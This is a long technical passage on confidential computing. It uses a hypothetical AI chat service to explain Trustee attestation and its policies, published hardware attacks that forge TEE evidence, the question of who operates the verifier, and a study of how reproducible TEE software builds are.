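3. **Evidence.** The CVM creates a temporary key pair and writes a short document containing the nonce and the public key. It puts the document's hash in the report data, and the processor signs the evidence. The CVM sends Trustee the evidence and the document, and can include the initdata.
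4. **Result.** The Key Broker Service forwards the evidence to the Attestation Service. If the check succeeds, the CVM receives a signed token containing the result and an expiry time. The token can also contain the CVM's public key.
5. **Secret.** The CVM asks for the weights key by name. If its policy allows the release, the Key Broker Service encrypts the weights key so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it.

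A CVM that requests a secret without completing hardware attestation gets error 401, and one that passes attestation but isn't authorized to receive that secret gets 403. The cookie or token lets the CVM fetch more secrets without repeating the whole exchange.

All of this runs over HTTPS, which lets the CVM check that it has reached the right Trustee. Without this check, the host could impersonate Trustee and supply its own secrets. The protocol doesn't specify how the CVM learns Trustee's public key. kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), a cloud provider's account of its own system, describes putting Trustee's address and certificate in the initdata, so the host can't redirect the CVM without changing the digest 3f6d.

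### How the nonce and the key stop forwarded evidence

HTTPS doesn't tell Trustee whether the program at the other end is inside the CVM. An attacker could ask for the weights key from an ordinary machine and present evidence from a genuine CVM elsewhere. The nonce and the temporary key prevent this. Suppose Trustee sends the nonce 52e0 and the genuine CVM's public key is K:

report data = H(nonce 52e0, public key K)

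| What the attacker sends | What happens |
|---|---|
| Evidence recorded last month | Trustee rejects it because it contains an old nonce |
| Fresh evidence from the genuine CVM, with the attacker's own public key | Trustee rejects it because the hash doesn't match the report data |
| Fresh evidence from the genuine CVM, with K | Trustee accepts it, but only the genuine CVM can decrypt the reply |

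This also depends on the software inside the genuine CVM never putting another party's key in its report data. The verifier can rely on that only because the measurements identify the software.

### The user's own connection

Users face the same problem when they connect to the chat service. Their software encrypts the connection with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, and a certificate shows that the other end holds the company's key, but not that it is inside the CVM. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who reads each request, forwards it to the genuine server and returns its answer. The user sees valid evidence, a valid certificate and a correct reply, and has no sign that anyone else read the prompt.

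A badly configured network can expose prompts even without an attack. Many services decrypt traffic at a gateway before passing it to the server. kvant warns that the gateway must pass traffic through to the CVM still encrypted, or anyone with access to the gateway's machine could read the prompts.

A common defence is to put the server's TLS public key, or its certificate, in the report data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls this robust, in contrast to designs that include only a nonce. The defence fails if the matching private key leaks. *TEE Anchor* assumes that a leak would take a physical attack on the machine. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, reply that faulty software could also expose the key, or a weak source of random numbers could make it predictable. They cite a flaw that let some AMD Zen 5 processors return poor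 random numbers while reporting success.

Sardar and colleagues modelled seven ways to tie evidence to a connection during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange that sets up encryption. Using ProVerif, a program that searches models of protocols for attacks, they found that none of the seven reliably prevented forwarding. One combined a nonce with the server's public key, as Edgeless Systems' Contrast does. The findings led to a public vulnerability notice, rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, for Cocos AI, another confidential-computing product. In September 2026, the researchers listed Contrast and Meta's AI as still vulnerable. They recommend performing hardware attestation after the handshake instead.

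Trustee's protocol also relies on a nonce and a public key, so an attacker who obtained a CVM's temporary private key could read the secrets that Trustee encrypted for that CVM. But the CVM replaces this key at every challenge, whereas a server may use one TLS key for months.

Gu and colleagues designed TLSLatch to protect user connections even if an attacker steals the certificate's key. Both ends of a TLS connection normally create one-time values and derive the connection's encryption keys from them. TLSLatch produces evidence that the server's value came from inside the CVM, and holds back the user's data until the user's machine has checked that evidence. Applications need no changes. In tests, small requests took 57% to 66% less time than with a design that ran one encrypted connection inside another.

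### Two policies

Trustee uses one policy to evaluate the evidence and another to decide which secrets to release. First, a hardware-specific module checks the evidence's signature against the manufacturer's certificates and extracts the measurements. The attestation policy then compares the measurements with reference values and grades the CVM on a scale from "affirming" (best) to "contraindicated" (worst). Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* explains that the attestation policy reflects how a type of machine boots, so most users can keep the default.

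The resource policy takes that result and the name of the requested secret, and decides whether to release it. A simplified version for the chat company might be:

```rego
package policy
import rego.v1

default allow = false

cpu := input["submods"]["cpu0"]

allow if {
  data["resource-path"] == ["chatco", "key", "weights"]
  cpu["ear.status"] == "affirming"
  cpu["ear.veraison.annotated-evidence"]["init_data"] == "3f6d"
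}
```

The grade isn't enough by itself, because the boot measurements are the same for a97c and e05b, the modified server that saves conversations. The last condition excludes e05b by requiring initdata 3f6d, whose agent policy allows only a97c.

Trustee's default resource policy has neither of these conditions. It releases any secret as long as the evidence doesn't come from the built-in test program that generates fake evidence. A requester therefore needs a real TEE, but can run anything inside it. The default policy in Intel's hosted verification service similarly checks that the evidence can be verified, but not whether the machine is trustworthy. An operator who keeps these defaults may see "attestation succeeded" in the logs even though e05b has received the weights key.

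### Withholding the key

With a strict resource policy, Trustee withholds the weights key from a server that fails the check, without anyone having to notice an alert or shut the machine down. If the host starts e05b in a genuine CVM with the looser initdata 88a0, Trustee returns a 403 error when the key is requested. The modified server still runs, but it can't decrypt the weights.

Red Hat suggests encrypting whole container images the same way when they contain proprietary material such as AI models. The CVM then can't unpack the software until Trustee releases the key.

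This protects whoever owns the secret. If a separate developer owned the weights, licensed them to the chat company and ran Trustee itself, the company couldn't use them with e05b. But if the company owns the weights, or anyone can download them, the company can keep an unencrypted copy and run e05b on an ordinary server. Software on a user's device can similarly protect the user's own secret, the prompt, by checking the evidence and sending the prompt only if the check passes.

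Trustee also can't take back a key after releasing it. If an attacker gains control of the server a week after it started, the key is already in the CVM's memory. Refusing later requests would stop new machines from starting but wouldn't affect the one already running.

### Where reference values come from

Someone has to give Trustee the values c416 and 3f6d. The build evidence and the runtime evidence meet at this step.

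The project planned for this early. A presentation at a 2022 conference, Linux Plumbers Conference's *Attestation and Verification* (2022), listed support for in-toto and SLSA among the design aims of the Reference Value Provider Service. Confidential Containers' *Reference Value Provider Service* describes the component as receiving provenance, verifying it and extracting reference values from it. The actual checks depend on a plug-in, or extractor, for each type of input:

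| Extractor | Input | Checks signatures? | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | A plain list of values | No | Always on |
| SWID/RIM | Manufacturers' manifests, so far tested with NVIDIA's GPU firmware | No | On by default |
| in-toto | in-toto provenance | Yes | Only with an optional feature flag |

Trustee can take reference values from signed provenance, but an operator has to enable that feature. The main command-line client uses the sample extractor. With this extractor, the service checks the administrator's key, not a build platform's signature, so the values are only as trustworthy as the administrator who enters them. The terminology obscures this difference, because the tool prints "Register provenance succeeded" even when someone registers an unsigned list of test values. The project's instructions also cover loading values through a Kubernetes configuration file, and describe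 the process for supplying reference values as "being refined".

Turning on the in-toto extractor would not finish the job for the chat company. The provenance contains the image digest a97c, but the evidence contains 3f6d, the digest of a document that mentions a97c. To join them, somebody has to:

1. verify the provenance that links commit 4be1 to image a97c;
2. generate an agent policy that allows only a97c, and put it in the initdata;
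3. hash the initdata to get 3f6d, and enter that digest in Trustee;
4. check where the CVM's firmware, kernel and root filesystem came from, and calculate the boot measurements they should produce.

A mistake in the second or third step breaks the chain without invalidating any signature. If an administrator entered 88a0 instead of 3f6d, Trustee would release the weights key to e05b. The provenance for a97c and the hardware's evidence would still be correct.

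In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) built a verifier module that could remove one of these manual steps. It checks that the agent policy matches the evidence, then lists the images and commands the policy permits. A resource policy could then require a97c by name, and the company wouldn't need to register a new digest each time it changed an unrelated setting in the initdata.

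The fourth step is harder because the components come from several suppliers, each with its own release schedule. kvant reports that most deployments spend more effort on managing reference values than on writing policies. There is still no settled standard for delivering these values to verifiers. *CoSERV* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, addresses the problem and allows for aggregators that collect values from many suppliers. An aggregator would save each verifier a lot of work, but it would be another organisation the verifier has to trust.

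### Who verifies the verifier

Anyone who can change Trustee's policies can decide which machines receive the key. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025), versions before 0.15.0 did not check whether a client submitting a new attestation policy had the administrator's key. A hostile host that could reach Trustee could have installed a policy that graded every CVM as "affirming". The flaw has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 in the vulnerability record.

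The verifier also has to parse complicated data from machines that haven't yet been verified. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that Trustee's hardware modules run as ordinary code within the service and rely on large libraries written in C and C++, languages in which memory errors are common. A bug in the module for one rare processor could compromise the checks for every processor. TrustMee runs each module in a sandbox, which limits what faulty code can reach, and includes the module's hash in the signed result so that the relying party can decide whether to trust the code that did the checking. The researchers measured less than 3 milliseconds of extra delay for SEV-SNP evidence when the sandboxed module could use the host's faster cryptographic code.

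Trustee is also a built artifact. NVIDIA's *Attestation* warns that the Docker configuration file in version 0.21.0 downloads images tagged "latest", which may not be version 0.21.0. An operator who uses the file unchanged therefore doesn't know exactly which verifier is running. NVIDIA lists digests to use instead.

Even a correct copy of Trustee gives its operator control over the result, so it matters who runs it:

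| Who runs Trustee | Who can change the verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The data's owner | The owner's administrators | The owner needs a secure place to run it |
| The cloud provider | The provider | The provider judges its own machines |
| Anyone, inside a TEE | Whoever can authorise changes to its software or policies | Somebody must check the TEE that contains Trustee |

The first arrangement fits the threat model best, because the owner has the most to lose from a bad decision. NVIDIA says an ordinary machine is enough for it, but recommends a separate trusted environment for production use. Red Hat describes a "trust anchor", a separate trusted cluster that holds the verifier, the keys and the build system, while the workloads can run elsewhere. This keeps the cloud provider out, but an intruder in that cluster could tamper with both the build and the check. The owner may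 also depend on outside services. For example, Trustee by default sends evidence from NVIDIA's GPUs to a verification service that NVIDIA runs.

Customers use a CVM to avoid having to trust the cloud provider. Letting the provider run Trustee is convenient but defeats much of that purpose, because the provider then decides whether the CVM is genuine. It still helps against an intruder who controls a host but can't reach Trustee.

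kvant runs Trustee inside a TEE on an IBM mainframe and calls the resulting chain of trust "close to unbreakable". This does make it harder for kvant's administrators to interfere. But a customer still has to know that Trustee is in that TEE, with the right code and policies, and kvant's post doesn't explain how to check. Official support for running Trustee inside Confidential Containers is still in development.

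Contrast's verifier, the Coordinator, runs in a confidential pod, and a command-line program on the customer's computer checks the Coordinator's evidence. According to Edgeless Systems, the expected measurements are built into that program. The customer therefore has to trust the downloaded program, which they can check through its provenance or by rebuilding it. If the provider supplied both the Coordinator and an altered copy of the program, the check would not show whether the Coordinator could be trusted.

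These arrangements don't help the chat service's users if the company controls the policy, because the company could approve e05b. Users need a verifier that is accountable to them, such as a Trustee instance run by the auditor. In what Red Hat calls the passport model, the server would send its evidence to the auditor's Trustee, receive a signed token and show it to each user. The user's software would check the auditor's signature and the expiry time, then encrypt the prompt with the public key in the token. Trustee's tokens also contain the raw evidence, so a user who doubts the auditor's verdict can recheck the evidence.

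## Attacks on the hardware that signs the evidence

Trustee's checks on the chat server all assume that the processor's signing key stays secret and that nobody can alter the CVM's memory from outside. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers broke both assumptions on server hardware. Some attacks needed a device inside the machine, but others needed only control of its software.

### What memory encryption leaves open

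The processor encrypts a CVM's data before sending it to ordinary memory chips outside the processor. Intel's earlier TEEs, on desktop chips, could also detect altered or outdated data. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that server TEEs lost these protections as Intel raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

The encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Someone who watches the traffic between the processor and its memory can therefore learn to recognise particular values without decrypting anything. The processor also can't detect when it reads back an old version of the data, because old data still decrypts correctly.

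To exploit these weaknesses, an attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board that goes between a memory module and its slot.

### Four attacks with an interposer

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads the memory traffic. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, the researchers extracted a signing key within 45 minutes. They then used forged evidence to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that relies on TEEs for privacy, and received the network's secret seed.

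Battering RAM redirects memory requests, so it can change data as well as read it. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the device costs less than 50 euros. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) report that they read and wrote protected memory on Intel SGX and extracted a key that Intel uses in hardware attestation. On AMD machines with the latest firmware, they report forging evidence and planting lasting backdoors in confidential virtual machines.

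TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the newer type of memory that TDX servers use. On Intel machines, a protected program certifies the keys that sign evidence, and that program's secrets pass through the encrypted memory. Chuang and colleagues recovered the program's key from a machine that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the best status. With it, they could sign TDX evidence for software running without a TEE. In one test, they ran a front end for a language model this way, and it also passed NVIDIA's check for confidential GPUs by using evidence from a GPU in another computer. On AMD machines, they extracted a program's keys from inside a CVM, but not the key that signs AMD's evidence.

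The newest attack, DDRop, makes chosen writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used it on Intel TDX to switch a victim's CVM into debug mode, which lets the host read the CVM's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The attacker could restore the original settings afterwards, leaving the victim's evidence unchanged. The researchers also started their own CVM and replaced its launch measurement with that of legitimate software, and the processor signed the false measurement.

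| Attack | Affected technology | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy, including a signing key |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Secrecy and integrity on both; a key on Intel; evidence on AMD |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy on both; a signing key on Intel |
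| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Integrity on both; secrecy and the launch measurement on TDX |

The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its system software. DDRop requires only one brief visit to install the device, and the rest of the attack happens through software.

### Forged evidence for the chat server

Suppose the operator of the chat company's machines extracts a signing key, then runs the modified server, e05b, on an ordinary computer. When Trustee sends a nonce, the operator writes the evidence by hand:

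| Field | What the forged evidence contains | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Boot measurement | c416 | No CVM started |
| Initdata digest | 3f6d | No agent policy is in force |
| Report data | Hash of the nonce and the operator's public key | The operator holds the private key |

Trustee finds a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the expected measurements, so it releases the weights key. If the auditor's Trustee issues a token on the same basis, users will encrypt their prompts with a key that the operator controls.

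The provenance for image a97c still verifies, and everything in it is true, but the server isn't running that image.

The stolen key can come from a machine other than the one that serves users. An attacker could buy one genuine server, extract its key, and use it to sign evidence for software running on any computer, unless the verifier accepts only particular processors.

DDRop achieves the same result without a stolen key. An attacker can start a CVM with altered firmware and overwrite the launch measurement that would have exposed it. That firmware can then extend the runtime registers with the digests of a kernel and command line it never loaded. The host already supplies the initdata digest, so it can supply 3f6d while the altered software ignores the policy.

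Provenance is also at risk if it depends on a TEE. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a build system that uses hardware evidence as the signature on its provenance. Its threat model excludes memory-bus interposers, so an attacker with a stolen key could forge the build record as well as the runtime evidence.

### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD both say that these attacks fall outside what their products protect against. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing its 2021 paper, where it had said that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy and no integrity protection against physical attackers. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel kept the same position for DDR5 machines in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025)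 that it plans no mitigations.

Intel offers a stronger memory mode, called cryptographic integrity, on some recent processors, and says it adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. DDRop can still forge the launch measurement of an attacker's own CVM in this mode. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has ruled out fixing the memory encryption of current processors through an update, so these machines will remain exposed as long as they are in use.

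Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. A cloud provider's own staff can open the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list suppliers who tamper with servers in transit and governments that compel access.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, takes physical attacks seriously but defends relying on large data centres, because an intruder would have to get past guards and biometric locks, and an inside job would probably involve several people who could leave traces or talk. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google and thinks it is a mistake to aim to remove the host from the set of trusted parties. In Glaze's view, the purpose of confidential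 computing is to make compelled disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

How far this defence helps depends on who physically controls the machine. If the chat company rents CVMs from a large cloud provider, its engineers can't reach the memory modules without an accomplice at the provider. If the company owns its servers, its engineers can fit an interposer in one maintenance visit. The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks then applies to attacks by the company itself, the party that users most want protection from.

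### Attacks through software alone

The vendors do promise protection from a cloud administrator who has no physical access, but researchers have also broken that protection on AMD. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's startup firmware, both of which AMD treats as untrusted. AMD's security processor keeps a table in memory that records which pages the host may access. Malicious firmware can misdirect the writes that set up this table, which lets the host read and change a CVM's memory and forge its evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports a 100% success rate.

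*Mior* (2026) reaches a similar result by redirecting the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The device lets the setup checks pass even though the protections are not in place. *SKYFALL*, another attack from 2026, uses data left in the processor's cache to read information from a CVM, but it doesn't forge evidence.

Few equivalent results exist for Intel, which is only weak evidence that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel's checks too, but found the mechanism proprietary and undocumented.

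A host can also attack through data it passes to the CVM at startup. The Ritual essay describes BadAML, an attack that hides code in the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. The CVM's kernel runs this code with access to private memory. TDX firmware can measure the tables, but according to the essay, Google publishes no signed values to compare the measurements with.

A host can often infer something about a program by watching which parts of memory it uses. In *TDXRay*, a response to research on Intel machines, AMD classes such techniques as known and out of scope for SEV-SNP, and leaves it to programmers to write code that reveals less.

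### Firmware versions and revoked keys

Hardware evidence includes the version of the processor's security firmware. When a vendor fixes a flaw like the one behind FABRICKED, a verifier can require at least the fixed version and reject machines whose operators haven't installed it. Someone has to raise this minimum after each fix. If the auditor's Trustee accepted any version with a valid signature, a hostile host could keep running the vulnerable firmware.

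Requiring a minimum version can't exclude the TEE.fail attackers, because they took their key from a machine that was already up to date. Updates have also failed to prevent follow-up attacks. SecurityWeek notes that the Battering RAM team had earlier broken AMD's protections with BadRAM, which used $10 of equipment. Battering RAM then got past the newer defences.

Once a vendor knows that a key has been stolen, it can revoke the key, and verifiers with current revocation lists will reject its signatures. But the vendor may not learn of the theft, because the thief has no reason to disclose it and evidence forged with the key looks genuine. The vendor could instead revoke the keys of every vulnerable processor, but that would also shut out all the honest operators who use them.

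Intel's processors allow a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identity and invalidates statements that others have signed about the old one. This could help a company that buys a used server and worries that the previous owner copied its key. It doesn't stop a dishonest owner from extracting the new key as well.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only particular processors they know to be in secure places. Many blockchain projects have moved toward this approach. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already required more than valid evidence for admission or began to do so.

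### Proving where a machine is

Ordinary evidence shows that a processor is genuine but not who has it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) proposes adding assurance that the machine is in a trusted data centre. The three largest cloud providers currently differ on this, as the Ritual essay describes:

| Provider | Does the evidence identify the provider? | Drawback |
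|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through a Microsoft certificate | The processor measures a Microsoft software layer, which then reports on the customer's software |
| Google Cloud | Not for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines | Anyone can run Google's published firmware at home and get similar evidence |
| Amazon Nitro | Yes, Amazon signs all of it | There is no memory encryption, so customers have to trust Amazon |

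Google was reportedly working on a way to tie TDX evidence to its own machines. Intel has published a scheme that any hosting company could use, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. But according to the essay, the necessary tools had not shipped, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead links a CVM's evidence to the host machine's own TPM, so a verifier can tie the CVM to a known physical server. The link is also meant to catch an operator who relays evidence from another location, a problem related to the forwarded evidence in the previous section. An industry registry with the same name has adopted this design for its second level of assurance, but the essay describes only the first level as operating. At that level, people confirm in person that a provider controls a given processor,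 which is hard to do for many machines.

One reader of the essay asked whether its advice came down to "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust" the big cloud companies. The author replied that the hardware fails when an attacker has physical access to the machine, and that a trusted location prevents this, though governments could still put pressure on the provider. This is a fair defence of a narrower promise: with a reliable location check and patched firmware, users don't have to trust everyone with an administrator's login, but they still have to trust the provider to keep attackers away from the hardware. If the chat company runs its own data centre, a statement signed by the company doesn't help users who distrust it.

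### What holds against each adversary

No location check protects against the chip vendor, which controls the root that all verifiers trust and could certify a key for a machine that doesn't exist. The Ritual essay speculates that Intel and AMD also keep the secret keys of the processors they ship, and that a government could order them to hand over those keys, but it offers no evidence that this has happened. Repeating a build on several vendors' hardware would reduce dependence on any one vendor, but the chat server itself still runs on one vendor's processor.

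The table assumes that the provenance for a97c comes from an ordinary build platform, which the adversary doesn't control, and that the verifier works correctly.

| Adversary | Evidence of what is running | Secrecy of prompts | Provenance of a97c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker | Holds at startup, but doesn't show a later break-in | Holds unless the server or its other software has an exploitable bug | Holds |
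| Cloud administrator without physical access | Holds only if the firmware has fixes for known attacks and the CVM is safe from hostile startup data | Holds under the same conditions, apart from what memory-access patterns reveal | Holds |
| Operator with physical access | Fails on machines vulnerable to the attacks that forge evidence | Fails on machines vulnerable to the attacks that read memory, or if forged evidence misleads users | Holds |
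| Chip vendor | Fails, because the vendor can certify false evidence | Fails if the vendor can also intercept connections or gain control of the host | Holds |

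## Reproducing a measurement from source code

Even if nobody has tampered with the processor and the auditor's Trustee receives genuine evidence with the boot measurement c416, the auditor can't tell from that number alone which kernel the CVM started or whether that kernel leaks memory to the host. If the auditor copied the reference value from the chat company's website, a match shows only that the server is running the software the company intended.

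*Reproducible builds for confidential computing* (2024), the slides of a FOSDEM talk, explains that any vendor that supplies reference values can attack its users by supplying the value of a malicious build, which will then pass the check. To prevent this, outsiders must be able to calculate the reference values from source code, which requires a reproducible build.

### Calculating the expected values

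The auditor, who has already read commit 4be1, could proceed like this:

1. Build the container image from 4be1 and check that its digest is a97c.
2. Generate the agent policy that allows only a97c, put it in the initdata, and check that the document's digest is 3f6d.
3. Build the CVM's kernel from its published source, which should give 71f3.
4. Build the root filesystem, put its root hash on the kernel command line, and hash the command line, which should give b8c2.
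5. Combine 71f3 and b8c2 with the extension formula and check that the result is c416.

The firmware also needs to be rebuilt from source and measured. This doesn't require a trusted execution environment (TEE). Oasis' *A Cup of TEE, Please* describes a command that rebuilds an application and recalculates its full set of TDX measurements on a computer without TDX. In *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026), a program inside an Amazon Nitro Enclave calculates another program's expected measurements by rebuilding that program from its definition.

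The auditor's build has to match the company's byte for byte. If the two kernels differ only in their recorded build date, the auditor's measurement won't be c416, and the auditor can't tell from the wrong value whether the cause was a different build date or a backdoor.

Checks on ordinary packages can be less strict. Google's OSS Rebuild service rebuilds popular packages from PyPI, npm and crates.io, and removes differences in details such as archive compression before comparing its copy with the published one. A processor does not remove such differences when it measures a CVM.

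### What makes two builds differ

Most causes of differences between builds are mundane. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* lists several that affect the kernel, and Reproducible Builds' *Archive metadata* covers those that affect archives.

| Cause | Example | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The kernel's version string includes the time of the build | Set a fixed time, such as the commit's date |
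| User and machine names | The kernel also records who built it and on which machine | Set fixed names |
| Build paths | Debugging information contains the full path of each source file | Build in a fixed directory, or have the compiler rewrite the paths |
| File order | An archive lists files in whatever order the disk returns them | Sort the files by name |
| Archive metadata | An archive stores the account number of each file's owner | Store fixed numbers |
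| Unpinned dependencies | An install command fetches the newest version of a library | Specify every dependency by digest |
| Embedded keys | The build creates a new key and puts it in the program | Supply keys after the build |
| Random choices | A kernel option shuffles the layout of data in memory | Publish the random seed and reuse it |

One crude fix is to tell everyone to use the same folder. VPSBG, a hosting company, publishes firmware for CVMs on AMD machines. The firmware's digest matches the expected value only if the source code is in `/root/AMDSEV/ovmf`, because a few modules record their own location.

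Signing keys are harder to deal with. The kernel can load extra code, called modules, while it runs, and many distributions sign these modules so that the kernel can reject foreign ones. Weißschuh (2026), in *The last step to secure reproducible distribution kernels*, explains that a new key for each build makes the result unreproducible, a published key provides no security, and a secret key prevents outsiders from repeating the build. A patch that Weißschuh proposed in January would remove the need for a key. The build would hash all the modules into a single root hash, much as dm-verity does for a disk, and put that hash in the kernel.

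Other causes are hard even to identify. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) searched for four common causes in about 86,000 packages whose rebuilds had differed. Build dates appeared in 14.8% of the packages, and the four causes together explained only 19.7%.

### Tools that control the inputs

Nix is a package manager designed so that a package depends only on its declared inputs. Developers list every source file, library and tool, and pin each download to its digest. Nix then runs the build in a sandbox that hides the rest of the machine. If a developer forgets to declare a library, the build usually fails, whereas an ordinary build might use whatever copy is on the machine without warning. Bazel, another build tool, also isolates build steps and tracks their inputs by digest. Yocto builds a whole Linux system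 from source.

Docker, which many teams use to build container images, gives weaker guarantees. According to Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves*, Docker aims to provide environments that behave alike, and its builds produce different results over time unless developers take special care. MobileCoin, a payment network, addresses this by publishing a prebuilt image of its build environment. But anyone who uses the image has to trust hundreds of megabytes of compiled software, which is very hard to audit.

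Nix doesn't guarantee identical results either, because a compiler can still behave randomly inside the sandbox. Malka and colleagues rebuilt 709,816 packages from versions of Nix's collection dating from 2017 to 2023. The share that matched the original bit for bit rose from 69% to about 91% over that period, apart from a sharp drop in June 2020. Only 6% of Python packages matched then, because an update to one installation tool had changed how it compiled Python files. By April 2023, 98% of Python packages matched.

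A rebuild can also match the original and still contain something nobody has checked. Trail of Bits reproduced Intel's build of the enclaves (protected programs) that sign SGX evidence. That build used Nix, but it downloaded a precompiled installer from Intel without checking its digest. If an attacker had replaced the installer, everyone who repeated the build could have got the same compromised result.

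The compiler raises the same problem. In 1984, Ken Thompson described how a malicious compiler could insert a backdoor into every program it compiles, including the next version of the compiler. StageX, a Linux distribution whose packages are container images, tries to remove this risk by building its compilers up from a 190-byte program, small enough for people to check by hand (Brousseau, *Reproducible builds made easy*). That program builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds the next, and so on up to GCC, a standard compiler, and then the compilers for languages such as Go and Rust.

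A StageX build first downloads its sources and checks their digests, then compiles them with no network access. Brousseau, whose employer helped fund StageX, reports that 100% of it is reproducible, compared with about 95% of Nix. StageX's figure is 100% because the project rejects any package that doesn't reproduce. Its collection is also much smaller than Nix's, so a team may not find everything it needs.

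### A study of 115 deployments

In September 2026, Wilde and colleagues published the first systematic study of whether outsiders can reproduce the measurements of TEE software. They took 95 projects from a public list of open-source SGX software and 21 from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces, with one project appearing in both sources. For each project, they looked for public source code and for a published measurement or released program to compare a rebuild with.

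| Result | Projects |
|---|---|
| Studied | 115 |
| Source code, reference value or both missing | 88 |
| Both available, so the team could test it | 27 |
| Reproduced from public documentation alone | 7 |
| Reproduced with help from the developers | 3 |
| Not reproducible, including the 88 | 105 (91%) |

Something was missing for 88 of the 115 projects, or 76.5%, though the paper's abstract gives the share as 80% and its body gives 77%. Of those 88 projects, 59 had published their source code but no reference value.

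The 91% therefore combines builds that failed the test with builds that the researchers couldn't test. Of the 27 they could test, 10 (37%) succeeded. For a live service, a user might compare a rebuild with the measurement in the server's evidence, even if the developers published no reference value. The study didn't count this possibility. Neither comparison is possible for closed-source services, because users can't rebuild them.

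None of the 31 academic projects was reproducible, and most of those were prototypes. Wilde and colleagues left them out when they looked at what distinguished the successes:

| Main build system | Reproducible | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Ready-made Docker image | 2 of 9 | 22.2% |
| Docker build instructions | 2 of 11 | 18.2% |
| Not stated | 3 of 57 | 5.3% |

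If the build system made no difference, a pattern this uneven would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time (p = 0.012). This is reasonable evidence of a link, but weak evidence that switching to Nix would make a project's builds reproducible. Teams that choose such tools probably already care more about reproducibility, and a project that doesn't state its build system probably documents little else. The top row has only seven projects, so one more failure would have cut its share to 29%.

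There was weaker evidence that the type of TEE mattered. The researchers reproduced 6 of 65 commercial SGX projects, 4 of 14 on SEV-SNP and none of the 3 on TDX, but these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

### What the developers said

The team also interviewed 12 developers of SGX software, half of them academics. Five called reproducibility essential for security, but only one described it as a priority in their own project, where a build that fails to reproduce blocks the release. Eight said it had little or no priority. One said companies know about the problem but "don't want to invest manpower".

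Seven developers associated "reproducible" with getting the same published results or program output again, as in a scientific experiment, and only three gave a definition close to the researchers' own. Six developers complained that they didn't control the build environment, which was the most common practical complaint. Another team in the company may run the build machines, or a dependency may change without warning.

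The work seems manageable for a company. One developer's team assigned an engineer to it for five or six weeks, and another developer estimated that it took 5% to 10% of development effort over the years.

In the study, the researchers reproduced all four successful SEV-SNP projects without any help. This is evidence against one developer's view that CVMs would make reproducibility "virtually impossible to guarantee" because they contain a whole operating system. However, four projects are too few to show that reproducing CVMs is easy.

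The results apply only loosely to confidential containers, because 95 of the 115 projects use SGX, and an SGX enclave usually holds one program, without a kernel or root filesystem to rebuild. The interviews covered only SGX developers, and those who agreed to talk may care more about the subject than those who didn't reply.

### Why particular builds failed

The researchers contacted the developers of all 20 projects that they couldn't reproduce alone, and learned the cause in nine cases.

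**Secret Network** is the blockchain whose test network the WireTap researchers joined with forged evidence. Its source code is public, but when Wilde and colleagues built version 1.14.0 for SGX, the measurement didn't match that of the release. The developers said the build wasn't reproducible because they sign the released program with a private key, and the study lists the cause as an embedded secret.

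A commenter in the project's GitHub discussion *Reproducible builds for enclave binaries* disputes that explanation. The commenter says SGX's measurement leaves out the signer, so an outsider could sign a rebuilt program with a dummy key and still get the same measurement if the rest of the build is reproducible. Trail of Bits describes the measurement in the same way. If they are right, the signature alone can't explain the mismatch, so something else in the measured program must differ.

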